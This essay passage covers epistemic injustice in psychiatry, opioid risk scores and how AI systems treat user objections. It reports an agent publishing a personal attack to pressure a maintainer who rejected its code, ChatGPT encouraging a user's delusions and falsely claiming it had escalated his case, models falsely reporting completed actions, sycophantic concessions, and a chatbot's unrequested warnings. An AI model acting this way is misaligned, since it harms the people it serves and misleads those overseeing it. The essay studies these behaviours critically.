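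Those who replied concede part of this criticism. Radoilska and Foreman (2023), in *Epistemic justice is both a legitimate and an integral goal of psychiatry*, argue that the cases were meant to illustrate how an injustice can occur, not how often it does. That answers the complaint about generalising only for writers who make no claims about frequency, and many writers do make such claims. Aftab (2023), in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, says that a psychiatrist need not believe everything she is told, but that justice requires her to give each statement the credence it merits and not to lower her usual standards for certain groups. His example is a psychiatric patient whose serious physical complaint doctors dismiss as psychosomatic.

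Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, reply that reports of such treatment have continued despite professional standards, so the standards may be inadequate or part of the problem. They return to the case of J.N., a woman whose clinicians wrongly took her fears about her husband's fidelity for a delusion. The clinicians relied on her husband, who said her accusations were delusional. Calling relatives, one of the safeguards Kious and colleagues describe, can therefore make an error worse if the relative has an interest in the answer. Jasna Russo, who writes from personal experience of psychiatry, goes further, arguing that diagnosis itself, not just the stigma attached to it, is a main cause of testimonial injustice.

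Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *What does epistemic injustice add?*, agree that the doctor in Aftab's example acts wrongly and even that the case is one of epistemic injustice, but they maintain that "bad clinical reasoning" already describes it. The two sides agree about what the doctor should have done and disagree mainly about whether the extra concept would improve practice or encourage too much deference to patients.

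Much of the dispute about prejudice can be set aside for AI systems, because they may discount what people say without anything Fricker would recognise as prejudice. The test is whether the system had independent grounds for doing so and checked what the person said. The consultant in Munich could fail this test even if his mistake was innocent.

The critics' point about diminished abilities is harder to dismiss. Many people with psychosis don't recognise that they are ill or need treatment, which psychiatrists call poor insight. *Antipsychotic Discontinuation through the Lens of Epistemic Injustice* (Speyer, Eplov and Roe, 2024) examines what happens when a patient with schizophrenia wants to stop taking antipsychotic drugs. Doctors have good reason to worry, because in trials the drugs cut the average risk of a relapse within a year from about 64 to 27 percent. But about a third of patients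 can stop without relapsing, and about a fifth get side effects and no relief from symptoms.

Speyer and colleagues say that psychiatrists have often attributed disagreement about treatment to "lack of insight". But about 90 percent of people with schizophrenia try to stop their medication within the first few years, so an attempt to stop is weak evidence that a patient lacks insight. If half of patients lack insight and everyone in that half tries to stop, then 80 percent of patients with good insight must also try, which makes an attempt only 1.25 times as likely from a patient who lacks insight. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient understands the risks has to ask about the patient's reasons for stopping.

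Doctors can also mistake withdrawal symptoms for a return of the illness, so a patient's attempt to stop taking a drug seems to prove that she needed it. Some patients do need the drug, and Speyer and colleagues want doctors to learn to tell withdrawal from relapse. They also think that doctors who refuse to help patients stop may leave them to do it alone, which could raise the risk of a relapse.

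In *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences* (October 2026), Lavalle, Russell and colleagues set out a plan for the first systematic mapping of research on how people with psychosis experience epistemic injustice. They ask whether some loss of credibility reflects the illness itself. Their review may improve on the existing evidence, which they describe as sparse, but it won't measure how large any effect is.

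### Opioid risk scores

In the United States, software already influences whether doctors believe some patients who report pain. States keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, called prescription drug monitoring programmes, and most states require doctors or pharmacists to check them. NarxCare, a product made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), analyses these records and gives each patient scores meant to indicate the risk of opioid misuse or overdose. The concern is legitimate, since opioids have killed a great many Americans and some people collect prescriptions from several doctors.

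Pozzi retells a case that the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *WIRED* in 2021. A woman called Kathryn had endometriosis, which caused severe abdominal pain that opioids mostly kept under control. During one hospital stay, staff gave her opioids for a few days, then sent her home without explanation while she was still unwell. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her. She learned that she had a high risk score, apparently because strong medication prescribed for her sick pets had counted towards her record. Even after working this out, she couldn't find a way to clear it.

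Kathryn had an innocent explanation that someone could have checked with a vet. But each new doctor saw the score before meeting her, and it made her request for pain relief look like a sign of addiction. Fricker is most concerned with prejudices that follow a person from one part of life to another. A shared database can have a similar effect even if no individual doctor is prejudiced.

Pozzi, drawing on the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, lists inputs to the score that may include how far a patient travels, how many doctors she sees, how she pays, and any history of sexual abuse or crime. Most of these have innocent explanations. People in rural areas travel further, and people with complicated illnesses see more specialists. Women report sexual abuse more often, so including it would raise their scores. A doctor who turns a patient away can also make her score worse, because if another doctor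 agrees to prescribe, she has an additional prescriber on her record.

Pozzi describes this as hermeneutical injustice, because the software in effect sets the meaning of "high risk of addiction" and neither patient nor doctor can dispute it. But Kathryn wasn't missing the concept, since she understood addiction and knew that it didn't apply to her. Her case seems closer to testimonial injustice, because doctors trusted a number more than her word. Pozzi has made that argument too. In *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, she responds to critics who say that she idealises ordinary medical practice. The critics have a point, because doctors disbelieved patients in pain long before risk scores existed. Back then, though, a patient could at least see another doctor who hadn't heard the first one's opinion.

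Bamboo Health says that its scores are meant to "aid, not replace, medical decision making", and that nobody should use them as the sole justification for providing or refusing a drug. But doctors have reasons to defer to the score, because if they prescribe to a patient with a high one, they risk being labelled as overprescribers and could even lose their licence. In interviews by Christi Hildebran and colleagues, one clinician described keeping the monitoring report secret from patients as much as possible. Another described leaving the room to fetch it and then telling patients that they hadn't been honest. Patients can't correct errors in a report they don't know about, and a clinician who uses the report to accuse them of dishonesty has already assumed that it is correct.

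According to Oliva, the system's success depends on whether doctors write fewer opioid prescriptions. By that measure, refusing Kathryn counts as a success regardless of her actual risk or pain. The system therefore receives no signal when it wrongly discredits someone.

Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, used internal industry documents and public records to trace how NarxCare spread. In 2017, the opioid manufacturer Purdue Pharma gave Virginia $3.1 million to connect NarxCare to electronic health records. Kabella and colleagues argue that such tools helped support an industry account of the opioid crisis that blamed patients and prescribers rather than manufacturers. This is a reason to want independent tests of the scores, though it doesn't show that they are inaccurate. NarxCare's maker sponsored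 a 2016 study that found the scores effective, and paid consultants carried it out.

In 2023 Bamboo Health published technical documentation describing a fairly simple statistical model. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the model with California's prescription records and a large insurance database. The inputs they took from the documentation concern doses and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies, and don't include trauma or criminal history. They measured precision, the share of flagged patients who really had the outcome the model was supposed to predict. The company had reported 0.75, meaning that one flag in four was a false alarm. The rebuilt models reached between 0.01 and 0.32, so even at best about two flags in three were false.

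The comparison isn't exact. Bamboo Health trained its model on overdose deaths, whereas Wang and colleagues had to predict other outcomes, such as whether a patient started medication for opioid addiction. They don't claim that the company's figures are wrong. The company's model may use inputs or processing steps that the documentation leaves out, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

NarxCare remains in wide use. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that more than 20 states had integrated it into their monitoring programmes, citing a 2023 article. Kabella and colleagues put it at 52 of the 54 programmes in US states and territories. NarxCare has not had to pass a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before going on sale, although Wang and colleagues note that FDA guidance counts software that produces a risk score for a disease as a medical device that needs oversight.

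## How chatbots and agents respond when people object

NarxCare's scores influence what a doctor believes about a patient, whereas chatbots and agents built on language models respond to the objector directly. Some have answered objections by commenting on the person's state of mind. The best-known cases vary widely in how well they fit the definition of the failure. In experiments, most models tested had the opposite problem and gave in to users who were wrong.

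### The agent that called a maintainer insecure

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The change replaced a slow array operation with a faster one in three places, which cut the running time by 36 percent according to the agent's own measurements. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, commenting that the task was "intended for human contributors".

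Within two hours, the agent had researched Shambaugh's earlier work, published a post attacking him, and linked to it under the closed request. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote there, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. In a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent argued that Shambaugh had refused a change with a 36 percent speed-up although Matplotlib had accepted one of his own with a 25 percent speed-up, and concluded that his motive was "ego and insecurity, not project protection". Shambaugh wrote in his own first post, which Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces in part, that the agent had also presented invented details as fact and searched the internet for personal information about him.

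In his second post under the same title, Shambaugh explains why he closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteer reviewers. He had also written up this task for beginners. Finding the speed-up, describing the solution and measuring it had taken him longer than making the change would have, and he thought that effort "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the change anyway.

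A reader of Shambaugh's blog replied that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too, and that rejecting the change on its merits would have avoided the dispute. Another reader answered that a human would at least have learned something from the feedback.

This is the recent public case that best fits the definition. The agent's only evidence of insecurity was that Shambaugh had made similar changes himself and refused this one. But a human wrote the earlier code, and Shambaugh had mentioned that difference. *Two Hours of War* discusses neither the project's policy nor the purpose of the task. It assumes that the code is good and that Shambaugh can recognise good code, and attributes his refusal to a flaw in his character. This follows Ballantyne's Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy almost step for step.

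Part of the agent's argument was ordinary disagreement. The view that projects should judge code on its merits doesn't depend on any opinion of Shambaugh's character, and the agent was apparently right that nobody had reviewed its code before he closed the request. The maintainers' later decision makes the agent look worse, but even if the speed-up had been excellent, the agent would have had no good grounds for calling Shambaugh insecure.

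The objection still worked as a correction because the agent could not merge its own code and could only pressure someone who could. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's blog instead of reading his account or the full discussion.

### How far the agent acted alone

The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later. Shambaugh's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), reproduces the operator's statement, which describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, and usually answered its questions with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly to its post, the operator replied,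 "you should act more professional".

The operator said that nobody instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh or reviewed the post before it went up. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding lines suggest that "not" is missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* also reports that the operator denied initiating the post, and quotes an apology that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

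The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended and gives it a personality file called a soul document. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." An agent that follows that line has an explanation for criticism in advance, which is closer to what Boudry and Braeckman call an epistemic defence mechanism than to an excuse invented afterwards. The file also included instructions to push back only "when necessary" and to avoid being unpleasant, so its contents didn't make the attack inevitable.

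It isn't clear who wrote the line about bullying. OpenClaw agents can edit their own soul documents, and the operator didn't know when the passage containing it had appeared. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he points out that the code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and that the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time,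 and has released no logs that would show who was responsible. The percentages are Shambaugh's personal judgement, and he was the target of the attack, though he argues both sides in detail.

If the operator directed the attack, the case is weaker evidence of how agents treat objections, because a human would have made the diagnosis and used the agent to spread it. Shambaugh thinks the danger to people in his position is much the same either way.

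### A patronising tone

OpenAI has acknowledged a milder habit in GPT-5.2 Instant, the most-used model in ChatGPT until OpenAI replaced it in March 2026. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced the replacement, said the old model could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The new model was meant to cut phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they aren't broken, although they hadn't suggested that they were. In another, a user wants help calculating the path of an arrow shot over a very long distance, and the model opens with a long explanation of why it won't help anyone hit a real target. The first reply makes an assumption about the user's feelings, and the second about the user's intentions.

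Neither reply discounts an objection, because neither user had objected to anything. Suppose a user points out that ChatGPT has given the wrong date for a battle. If the reply tells the user to take a breath and then corrects the date, it is patronising but accepts the correction. If it soothes the user and repeats the wrong date, it treats the objection as a symptom. OpenAI's examples include neither case, so its admission is evidence only of a tone that could accompany discounting.

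The announcement gives examples of the change of tone but no measurements of it. Even the new model's sample answer tells the person looking for love that they tend to want authenticity and depth. The answer also mentions that they are about to move to New York, so the model may have been drawing on earlier conversations.

### Claude's long-conversation reminder

In 2025 Anthropic began inserting a block of instructions into long conversations with Claude. Fitzgerald quotes several of them in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Claude was to stop opening its replies with praise, to evaluate the user's theories critically, and to point out errors and missing evidence. If it noticed signs that someone might unknowingly be experiencing "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", it was to avoid reinforcing their beliefs.

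Users could see these instructions because they appeared in the log of Claude's reasoning. Some felt insulted that a program had been told to watch them for mental illness. One user complained that every long conversation eventually turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were, and that this made Claude useless for extended work. Fitzgerald says the reminders led people to doubt their own thinking and were most harmful to those with a history of mental illness. He cites users' reports but no measurements.

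His description of the reminder is also harsher than the passages he quotes. He says Claude was told to treat long conversations as inherently suspicious, but the mental-health instruction applied only if Claude noticed signs of illness. Still, the length of a conversation determined when Claude received the instruction. This is partly justified, because delusions that involve a chatbot can build up over weeks, but a conversation's length is no evidence about whether the user's latest claim is true.

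Most of the reminder directed Claude towards the content of what people said, as the definition requires. A user can answer a specific criticism of their theory. The mental-health instruction carried more risk, because a model might treat disagreement as a sign of a mental-health problem. For example, if a user insists that Claude has misread her proof, and Claude takes her persistence as a sign of mania, it will stop looking for the misreading, which would be the failure defined at the start. Fitzgerald gives no example of Claude rejecting a correct objection in this way, so the reminder is better described as an instruction that could lead Claude to discount correct objections than as a known case of it doing so.

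Fitzgerald wants safety measures of this kind to operate where users can't see them. This would spare people the insult, but it would also take away their chance to respond. Doctors who hide a prescription monitoring report from a patient create the same problem.

Anthropic described its approach again around the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. That account describes training and guidance on sensitive conversations in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes and the model receives before every conversation. It doesn't mention the reminder. Anthropic also acknowledged a version of the users' complaint. It had trained one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to push back more, and found in testing that this could "feel excessive to the user". It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

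### Chatbots that fed delusions

Anthropic had reason to worry about models that agree too readily. In May 2025 Allan Brooks spent weeks talking to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that the fate of the world depended on him. With his permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, more than a million words long, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

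A system that could never give a person's word less weight couldn't respond well in a case like this. But a system could have stopped encouraging Brooks without diagnosing him. A security expert could have tested the supposed weaknesses, and no signal from the future could show that anyone is immortal. Checking his claims would have protected him, just as checking the night nurse's claims protects her from a system that dismisses her because she is tired.

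When Brooks realised what had happened, he objected and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and when he asked whether this was true, it said it had triggered a review manually. A few hours later it told him the conversation was marked as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation.

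Brooks's objection to ChatGPT reached nobody who could act on it. This kind of failure is easy to miss because ChatGPT accepted everything he said and praised him for saying it, so by most measures it took his objection seriously. If he had believed ChatGPT, he might never have complained by another route. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he replied that this was a serious report of psychological harm, he received a general message about the model's errors. A third attempt, with files of excerpts attached, was no more successful. Another distressed ChatGPT user, who died that April, had believed that the chatbot was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

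Developers now test whether their models encourage delusions. In Anthropic's audit, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, and another Claude model grades the transcript. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85 percent lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusion. Anthropic reports these scores relative to Opus 4.1, so they don't show how often the newer models still encourage a delusion.

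In a harder test, the model continues a real conversation in which an older Claude may already have been too agreeable. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37 percent of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent, and Opus 4.5 in 10 percent. Some of the conversations may not have needed a change of course, because Anthropic didn't select them for bad behaviour. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to its training in pushback, which users could find excessive.

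Anthropic also tests how its models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm. In conversations with several exchanges, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.1. When the models had to continue real conversations that had already gone badly, Opus 4.5 scored 91 percent and Opus 4.1 scored 36 percent. Anthropic thinks the newer models do better partly because they can acknowledge a person's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them.

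These tests measure whether a model looks after a vulnerable person. The longer conversations also test whether it refuses too much or is overbearing when it offers help, and a separate test measures how often it refuses harmless questions, such as one about research on suicide prevention. Every model tested refused fewer than 0.1 percent of these questions. None of the reported results show whether a model accepts a correct objection from someone who is distressed or deluded. If a man in crisis tells Claude that the helpline number it gave him doesn't work, Claude should check the number.

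### Correction and manipulation

Experiments with simulated users can measure both errors at once. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3. They gave each model competition mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions in law, medicine, science and other subjects. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way four times in a row, and separated those it got right from those it got wrong.

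A scripted user then told the model that it was wrong and named a different answer. This answer was wrong if the model had been right, and correct if the model had been wrong. The wording was the same in both cases and never included an argument. In some conversations the user just disagreed or kept repeating the answer, while in others the user claimed expertise or cited a textbook. The basic experiment included about 23,000 conversations.

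A model that gives in to 90 percent of correct users may be good at recognising its mistakes, or it may give in to everyone. To tell these apart, the researchers used signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. It treats the model as having some level of conviction that the user is right, and as giving in when that level passes a threshold. Discrimination is how much higher the conviction tends to be when the user is right than when the user is wrong. Willingness to concede depends on how low the threshold is.

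Let H be the share of correct users to whom the model gives in, and F the share of incorrect ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. The two measures are then

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

A discrimination of 0 means the model gives in equally often to right and wrong users. A positive threshold means it tends not to give in, and a negative one means it tends to give in. GPT-6 Luna gave in to 60.8 percent of correct users who claimed expertise and 6.7 percent of incorrect ones. These shares convert to 0.27 and −1.50, so its discrimination is about 1.77 and its threshold about 0.61. The published values in the table are slightly lower because the researchers adjusted for extreme rates.

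| Model, when the user claims expertise | Gives in to wrong users | Gives in to right users | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, told to change its answer only on evidence | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 75% | 90% | 0.62 | −0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 92% | 0.48 | −1.15 |

DeepSeek accepted far more corrections than GPT-6 Luna, but it also abandoned 82 percent of its correct answers. Llama gave in to at least 96 percent of users under every kind of pressure, whether the users were right or wrong. When users only asked the models to double-check, the models changed between 0 and 21 percent of their correct answers, so most of the concessions were a response to the disagreement.

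### What an instruction to resist pressure does

The second row of the table is the most relevant to discounting. It shows the effect of an instruction to treat insistence, claims of expertise and appeals to emotion as reasons to re-check an answer, but not as reasons to change it. This resembles the distinction between an objector's state and the content of the objection. With this instruction, GPT-6 Luna gave in to almost no incorrect users, but the share of correct users it listened to also fell, from 61 to 32 percent. Its discrimination between the two hardly changed, and it got worse when users simply disagreed.

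The instruction mainly moved the models' threshold for conceding. Among users who claimed expertise, Llama's concessions fell from 97 to 11 percent when the user was incorrect and from 99 to 38 percent when the user was correct. Basta and colleagues tested three models with the instruction and found a reliable improvement in distinguishing correct users from incorrect ones only in Llama, partly because it had previously given in to nearly everyone. The smallest Ministral model barely changed its behaviour.

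The value of a higher threshold depends on how often objections are correct. With the instruction, GPT-6 Luna keeps 6 more correct answers for every 100 incorrect objections but misses 29 more corrections for every 100 correct ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, the instruction helps only when fewer than about 17 percent of objections are correct.

GPT-6 Luna consistently got 1,306 of the screened questions right and 148 wrong. If people objected to its answers at random, only about 10 percent of their objections would be correct, and the instruction to resist pressure would help. But if they were twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one (a likelihood ratio of 2), about 18 percent would be correct, and the model would do slightly better without the instruction. Developers who tell a model to resist pressure are therefore assuming something about how often its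 users' objections are correct, whether or not they have measured it. Anthropic's choice between more pushback and more warmth may involve a similar assumption.

### Claims the model cannot check

Five of the seven models (both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models) conceded more often when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The citation also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the user never reported what it said, and the models had no way to look it up. DeepSeek conceded to 97 percent of users who cited an invented book and 93 percent of those who cited a real one.

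More forceful wording had little effect on most models, but the two GPT-6 models made fewer concessions when statements were stronger. The stronger statements included grander claims of expertise and more emphatic descriptions of a source, as well as blunt phrases such as "simply unacceptable". The two models may have been discounting objections from people who seemed upset, or they may have been sensibly discounting boasts. Some of the estimates for particular kinds of pressure were also too unstable to interpret.

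The researchers then tested the models as customer-support agents that could change the email address on an account only if the system reported that the user had passed a verification check. Five of the seven models never broke this rule in 960 conversations each without valid verification, and they made the change for at least 98 percent of verified users. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. These models could rely on the verification result, and a user's insistence or claimed authority didn't override it.

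The smallest Ministral model was the main exception. It changed the address for 36 percent of unverified users who claimed authority, and for at most 5 percent under any other kind of pressure. The middle-sized Ministral model refused half of the verified users. In a fifth of its conversations with verified users, it said it had changed the address when it hadn't, the same kind of false assurance ChatGPT gave Brooks.

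The study has some limits as a test of how models treat corrections. The questions that a model gets wrong may be harder, which affects the measure of discrimination. The models also asked the user a clarifying question in about 17 percent of the conversations about answers, but the scripted user never replied, so the study can't show how much asking would help. Asking for a reason is often the best response to an unexplained objection, and it is what the hospital system should do when the night nurse tells it to stop.

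After each conversation, the researchers asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually acknowledged that it had, but the middle-sized Ministral denied it in about 30 percent of the cases where it had given in to a user who was wrong. The exact figure is uncertain because human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations. Even so, a model's own account is weak evidence of why it accepted or rejected an objection.

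### The same argument from a user and from nobody

If a model weighs an objection according to who made it, the same argument should have a different effect when it isn't attributed to anyone. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *Challenging the Evaluator* with eight models and questions from five collections. For each question, they took an answer from the model under test and a conflicting answer from another model. In one condition, they presented the second answer as a user's reply to the first. In the comparison condition, they showed the model both answers together and asked which was more accurate.

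Seven of the eight models chose the opposing answer more often when it came from a user than when they compared the two answers side by side. GPT-4.1, for example, abandoned 23.5 percent of its correct answers when a user supplied the full opposing argument, and 13.4 percent in the side-by-side comparison. These seven models gave an argument extra weight when it came from a user, rather than discounting it. Only GPT-4o mini chose the opposing answer less often when it came from a user.

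The most persuasive reply was just "The answer should be" followed by the letter of an answer. The models adopted that answer 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent when the user gave a full argument. Kim and Khashabi measured the benefit of each style by subtracting the share of correct answers the models abandoned from the share of wrong answers they corrected. The bare assertion did badly on this measure, and they concluded that it makes models give in whether or not the user is right.

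Signal detection theory gives a different picture. The table applies the formula for discrimination to the average rates for the eight models.

| How the model meets the opposing answer | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31% | 56% | 25 points | 0.64 |
| Full argument from a user | 45% | 66% | 21 points | 0.54 |
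| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 43% | 65% | 22 points | 0.56 |
| "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% | 17 points | 0.77 |

By this measure, the models distinguished right users from wrong ones at least as well after a bare assertion as in the other conditions. They were much readier to give in, and the difference in percentage points shrinks as both rates approach 100. When calculated for each model separately, discrimination is higher after the assertion than in side-by-side judging for six of the eight models. The exceptions are two Llama models that gave in almost every time. These figures are rough, because small errors have a large effect when rates are near 100 percent. But they suggest that the models' main problem was a low threshold for giving in, which a developer can change, and not a loss of judgement.

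The side-by-side condition is also a practical way to apply Christensen's Independence principle. A system that receives an objection could compare its own answer and the objector's as two unsigned proposals before it considers who made either. Kim and Khashabi similarly recommend that users open a new conversation and ask the model to evaluate both answers. The comparison works only if the objector has supplied an alternative, so it would do little for a nurse who can say only that something looks wrong.

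Models can also fail to accept corrections. In *Feedback Friction*, a 2025 experiment, Dongwei Jiang and colleagues let models retry problems they had got wrong, using feedback from a second model that had access to nearly complete correct answers. Even strong models failed to make full use of the feedback. In the same year, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep an answer when shown that they had given it, but also gave contrary advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify. A model can therefore keep its answer despite correction in one setting and drop it too readily in another, without having formed any view of the person who objected.

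### An experiment nobody in this group has run

None of these experiments varied the objector's apparent emotional state or diagnosis while keeping the objection the same. Basta and colleagues came closest by having their user claim to be a student, a manager or a government regulator in some conversations, but they combined those results with the ones for plain disagreement. Kim and Khashabi compared casual and formal wording, and Anthropic's tests include distressed users but no matched calm ones. These studies therefore can't show whether a language model gives less weight to a correct objection because the person making it seems angry, exhausted or mentally ill.

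In a simple experiment, a user would tell the model that a dose is ten times too high. She would be calm in one version, furious in another, and in a third she would mention that she has bipolar disorder. She would be right in half of the conversations and wrong by the same margin in the other half. Because the researchers would decide when she is right, her mood and diagnosis would carry no information about the dose, and a model that can do the calculation would have no reason to treat the three versions differently.

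If the model accepted fewer of the furious user's objections, both correct and incorrect, her anger would have raised its threshold for accepting them. If it rejected more of her correct objections but no more of her incorrect ones, her anger would have made it worse at telling the two apart. The opposite could also happen, since a model trained to comfort people might give in to her because she is upset. The user should also be able to answer questions, so that a model that asks her what she has noticed benefits from asking. Adapting Basta and colleagues' design would take little more than adding one sentence to the user's message, such as "I haven't slept for two days."

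## When an objection may be set aside

A model that gave a furious user's objections less weight than a calm user's would be following an argument that people use too. It has four steps:

1. The overseer is impaired.
2. The impairment affects this objection.
3. The objection is therefore no evidence about whether the action is wrong.
4. The system may therefore carry on.

Each claim in the argument needs its own evidence. The argument is tempting because the first claim is usually the easiest to establish. For example, a roster is enough to show that a nurse is tired.

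### Impairment and the particular decision

Courts in England and Wales regularly use the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* to decide whether a sick or confused person's refusal counts. The Act covers decisions by people aged 16 and over about matters such as their own care, money or home. Under its opening principles, everyone must assume that a person can make a decision until someone establishes that she can't. Nobody may conclude that she can't before taking all practicable steps to help her, or merely because her choice is unwise. The Act's explanatory notes give two examples of help: finding a place where the person feels comfortable, and bringing in an expert to help her express her views.

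Under the Act's functional test, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision. She lacks capacity if she can't do all of these because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Anyone who thinks she lacks capacity has to show that this is more likely than not.

Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the capacity test applies to "a specific decision at a particular time". Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't decide a complex financial question but may still be able to choose what to buy at the local shop. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that an assessor should first ask whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment explains any inability.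 An assessor who starts with the diagnosis is more likely to see its effects in whatever the person says.

A 1994 case, decided before the Act, shows that a person with a serious impairment can still be capable of making a particular decision. A 68-year-old patient with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, had gangrene in his foot. The surgeon put his chance of survival without an amputation at 15 percent, but the patient refused the operation. He falsely believed that he had had an international career in medicine. The judge found that he nevertheless understood the treatment, believed what the doctors told him about it and had made a clear choice. The court barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent. Doctors treated the foot by other means, and he survived the immediate danger.

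The law is only an analogy for the night nurse, because she is deciding on someone else's treatment, and a mistake could harm a patient who never agreed to take the risk. But its procedure would work well in her case. The hospital system would presume that she can judge this dose and leave the burden of proof with whoever doubts it. It would also help her explain her objection before concluding that she has no reason for it. A tired nurse who struggles to answer "Why?" may find it easier to answer "Is it the drug, the amount or the patient?"

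The functional test has well-known weaknesses, most of them in the requirement that a person be able to use or weigh information. LAG's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a chapter in a legal textbook, has nine numbered paragraphs on that ability and four on the other three abilities combined. An assessor can check fairly directly whether someone has understood a risk, but it is much harder to tell whether they can't weigh it or have weighed it and care less about it than the assessor would.

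In 2015, a London hospital asked a judge to declare that a woman lacked the capacity to refuse dialysis. She had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt, and her doctors thought the kidneys would probably recover. She said that she didn't want to live without her "sparkle". The hospital argued that she was unable to weigh her good prognosis. The judge decided that she had weighed it and given other things more importance, so her refusal stood, and she died.

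The test can also miss an impairment. In the early 2000s the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia, most of whom understood and reasoned about their treatment well. Some still cared more about being thin than about staying alive. If the illness had changed their values, a test of reasoning would not detect it. Some people with damage to the front of the brain describe a sensible plan in an interview but then can't follow it at home.

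Another difficulty is who gets tested. In a 2004 study, Vanessa Raymont and colleagues interviewed 159 patients on acute medical wards and judged that 50 lacked capacity. The patients' medical teams had recognised only 12 of the 50. A likely reason is that most patients accept what their doctors propose, and doctors have little cause to question the capacity of someone who agrees with them. In 2014 a House of Lords committee found that some care staff were using the presumption of capacity as a reason not to intervene, which left vulnerable people at risk.

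An AI system that looks for impairment only after an objection would repeat the doctors' mistake. If a nurse is too tired after fourteen hours on shift to judge whether to stop a dose, she is also too tired to judge whether to approve one. The hospital system should therefore be just as ready to question the last change she accepted. If it questions only her refusals, her fatigue isn't the real reason.

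### What the origin of an objection proves

Even if the nurse is impaired and the impairment produced this objection, it doesn't follow that her objection is no evidence about the dose. Logicians call this inference the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but other chemists could test the structure without relying on his.

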